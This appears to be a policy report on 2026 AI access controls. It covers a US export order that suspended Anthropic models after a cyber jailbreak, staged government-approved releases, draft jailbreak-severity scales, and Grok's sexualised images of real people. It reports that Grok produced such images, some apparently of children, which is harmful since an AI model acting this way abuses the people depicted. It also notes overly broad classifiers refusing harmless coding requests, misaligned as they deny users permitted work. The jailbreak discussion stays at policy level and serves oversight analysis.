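The order gives other developers a reason to collect identity documents, since a developer that had already checked passports could have kept serving its American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. But nationality is a poor predictor of who will commit cybercrime, because many criminals are American and most foreign users are harmless. Anthropic was already blocking users in countries the US regards as adversaries.

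#### Was the order justified?

The order prevented little harm if the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. In an analysis of the research, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, found no risks that other public models don't also pose, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

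The government also seems to have treated similar problems differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, reports that in April AISI found a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many kinds of request, within six hours of testing. It also notes that the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said other departments hadn't reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require their review.

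Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request, and the company named in news reports said the suspicion was baseless. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A disagreement over who belonged in a verified tier may therefore have contributed to everyone losing access to a product.

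A pause of a day or two was defensible because the possible harm was large and officials couldn't be expected to take a company's word about its own product. The suspension became harder to defend once officials had time to run the same test on other models, yet it lasted about two and a half weeks. It may also have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground".

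#### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known organisations more than any safeguard. Ordinary users waited longer, and the product they got back was stricter than before.

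The suspension may also have taught developers to keep bypasses secret, since Anthropic lost its newest model because of Amazon's report. Anthropic instead opened a programme through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* welcomes the programme's openness but criticises its narrow scope. It adds that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes entirely.

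### Who could use GPT-5.6 Sol?

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers instead of the public. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback. OpenAI didn't publicly name the approved customers at the time, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

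OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that the model didn't reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to government approval as a "long-term default" because that keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. It complied with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

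OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had run further tests. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve (Quartz, 2026). Nobody appears to have published those concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13-day delay made the model any safer.

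This was an access tier in which the government helped decide who got access. Critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the tier itself. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing company by company, with no law or oversight.

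OpenAI and Anthropic also give refused applicants little explanation. But someone OpenAI turns away can still apply to Anthropic, while the government can bar a company from every American model. Altman confirmed that the administration and OpenAI were discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government bought one, it would decide who could use a product it partly owned and when rival products could launch.

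The administration defends its system as voluntary. In an executive order of 2 June, it asked developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release and to help choose "trusted partners" for early access. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, and after the Fable 5 order, few developers are likely to refuse.

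RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials evaluate general-purpose models but sets out their powers in a published law. The US order uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers, so a developer's customers can't predict when they might lose access or have to wait for it.

### When does a bypass justify action?

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a rule that any jailbreak justifies a shutdown would keep every capable model off the market. Officials and developers need a way to distinguish dangerous jailbreaks from trivial ones.

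In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

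CNAS made a similar proposal a few days before Anthropic published its draft.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate score |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
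| Does it work for long autonomous tasks or only single answers? | No separate score | Depth |

Under Anthropic's draft, the assessor scores the four criteria and adds up the results. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. The Amazon bypass, which led to Fable 5 being taken offline, would probably have been rated as minor, at CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same.

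That result is convenient for Anthropic, so it matters who does the scoring. Capability gain depends on which other tools the assessor compares the model with, and a developer could choose a comparison that favours its own model. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models from several companies, which would show whether rival products have the same weakness. The agencies are less likely than a developer to be lenient, but they might exaggerate a risk to justify an order they had already given.

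Anthropic's draft also favors caution. An assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if the problem will take a long time to fix, but can't lower it. This guards against a company arguing for a lower level than it should have, but it also means an assessor can't correct the formula when it sets the level too high.

A score is useful only if people know what response it should lead to. Anthropic says it will start deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. CNAS lists possible responses, including fixing the bypass, limiting access to verified users and shutting the model down, but doesn't say which response fits each level. Limiting access to verified users deserves more attention than it got in June. Fable 5 could have stayed available to approved security teams while Anthropic worked on the new classifier, and the public would have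 lost only the cyber capabilities.

### What did Grok show about payment?

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, studied the images Grok posted over 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexualised ones an hour, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Researchers warned that a few of the images appeared to show children.

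Fear of incidents does not always make companies too cautious. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that Grok had few safeguards, while other major AI providers had stricter filters. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Holding users accountable afterward does not keep the victim's picture from spreading in the meantime.

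On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers had given the company their names and payment details, so the police could in theory find them more easily. But non-subscribers could still make images in Grok's separate app and on its website, according to Holyrood. A UK government spokesperson said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

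Five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the rule applied to everyone, including subscribers. X also kept the paywall, so only subscribers could make or edit other images through Grok on the network. The block may not have worked fully, since TechSpot mentions reports that people could easily get around it.

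#### A weak trust signal

A trust signal is useful if harmless users are much more likely to have it than malicious ones. Suppose 1% of users want to make abusive images, and 10% of the other users subscribe. If 10% of the abusers subscribe too, they are still 1% of subscribers, so the company can't infer intent from payment. If 20% of them subscribe because they want the feature badly, their share rises to about 2%, and a subscriber is more likely to be an abuser than a non-subscriber is.

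The reported evidence is limited but fits this worry. Ashley St Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts making explicit images of her already belonged to verified users. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods.

The paywall may still have reduced the total number of explicit images, since most users don't subscribe and Grok seems to have made noticeably fewer afterwards. A fee can deter people who only make such images because it is free and everyone else is doing it. But any fee also deters harmless users, so the paywall worked more like a rate limit than like verification.

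Letting subscribers keep undressing people would have been unreasonable even with better verification. A tier is worth having when it preserves something valuable for honest users, and hardly anyone has a good reason to sexualise a stranger's photograph. In Oh's sample, 85% of the images Grok posted were sexualised. Some may have shown consenting or imaginary people, but the harmful share was clearly far above the one in 1,000 that might justify a careful search for the few bad requests. A blanket restriction would block few legitimate uses, such as a swimwear shop editing pictures of its own models.

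#### How regulators responded

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case.

California's attorney general also began an investigation, and several countries blocked access to Grok, according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok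 and X recommender systems* notes that the Commission had fined X €120 million in December for other breaches of the Digital Services Act.

X added the wider block five days after the paywall, when Ofcom's investigation had hardly begun and the Commission hadn't yet opened its own. Public anger and the threat of a ban in Britain probably influenced the decision more than formal legal action did.

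### What do current laws require or reward?

Lawmakers have written most rules on user safeguards with minors or illegal content in mind. They rarely say anything about verified professionals.

| Rule | What it asks for | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | A plan for responding to suicidal users, plus extra protection for known minors | Blanket rules for crises, differentiated rules for minors |
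| UK Online Safety Act | Age checks for pornography and action against illegal images | Differentiated rules for legal adult content, blanket rules for illegal content |
| EU Digital Services Act | Large platforms must assess and reduce serious risks, and platforms open to minors must protect them | Either |
| EU AI Act | No AI that exploits someone's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm | Blanket rules |
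| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Honest claims and no unfair harm to consumers | Either |
| June 2026 export order | A licence before foreign nationals could use two models | Differentiated rules on paper, a blanket one in practice |

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referring people to crisis services. This covers all users, so the company doesn't have to work out who is vulnerable. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

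Because the duties depend on what a company "knows", a company that estimates its users' ages may take on duties that a rival avoids by not checking. Lawmakers could remove this incentive not to check by requiring companies to make a reasonable effort to find out, but then more adults would have to prove their age.

In the UK, sites that show pornography must check users' ages. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The fine shows that Britain will punish a business for failing to tell adults from children, although this provider wasn't an AI company. Age makes no difference to the rules on illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The same month, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop such material from spreading.

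The Digital Services Act leaves more of the choice to the company. Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the risks its services create (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). X could try to do this with a block for everyone or with different rules for different users. Under the law, platforms also needn't collect extra personal data just to find out whether someone is a minor. That protects privacy but makes strict age-based rules harder to enforce.

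The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no detailed rulebook for chatbots and relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Its inquiry could favour either kind of restriction, because a company has to keep its promises whether it offers special protection for teenagers or the same protection for everyone. The inquiry could also lead companies to promise less.

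None of these laws appears to require AI developers to verify the identity of all their users. The export order came closest, and it applied to one company for less than three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build their verification programmes for security professionals and biologists, so they can change or close them.

People harmed by a chatbot also have stronger legal rights than people it wrongly refuses. Under SB 243, someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A programmer who loses a day's work to a mistaken block generally has no comparable claim. The Digital Services Act partly corrects this by requiring platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to let the user complain. It does much less for users whose accounts stay open but whose questions the chatbot keeps refusing to answer.
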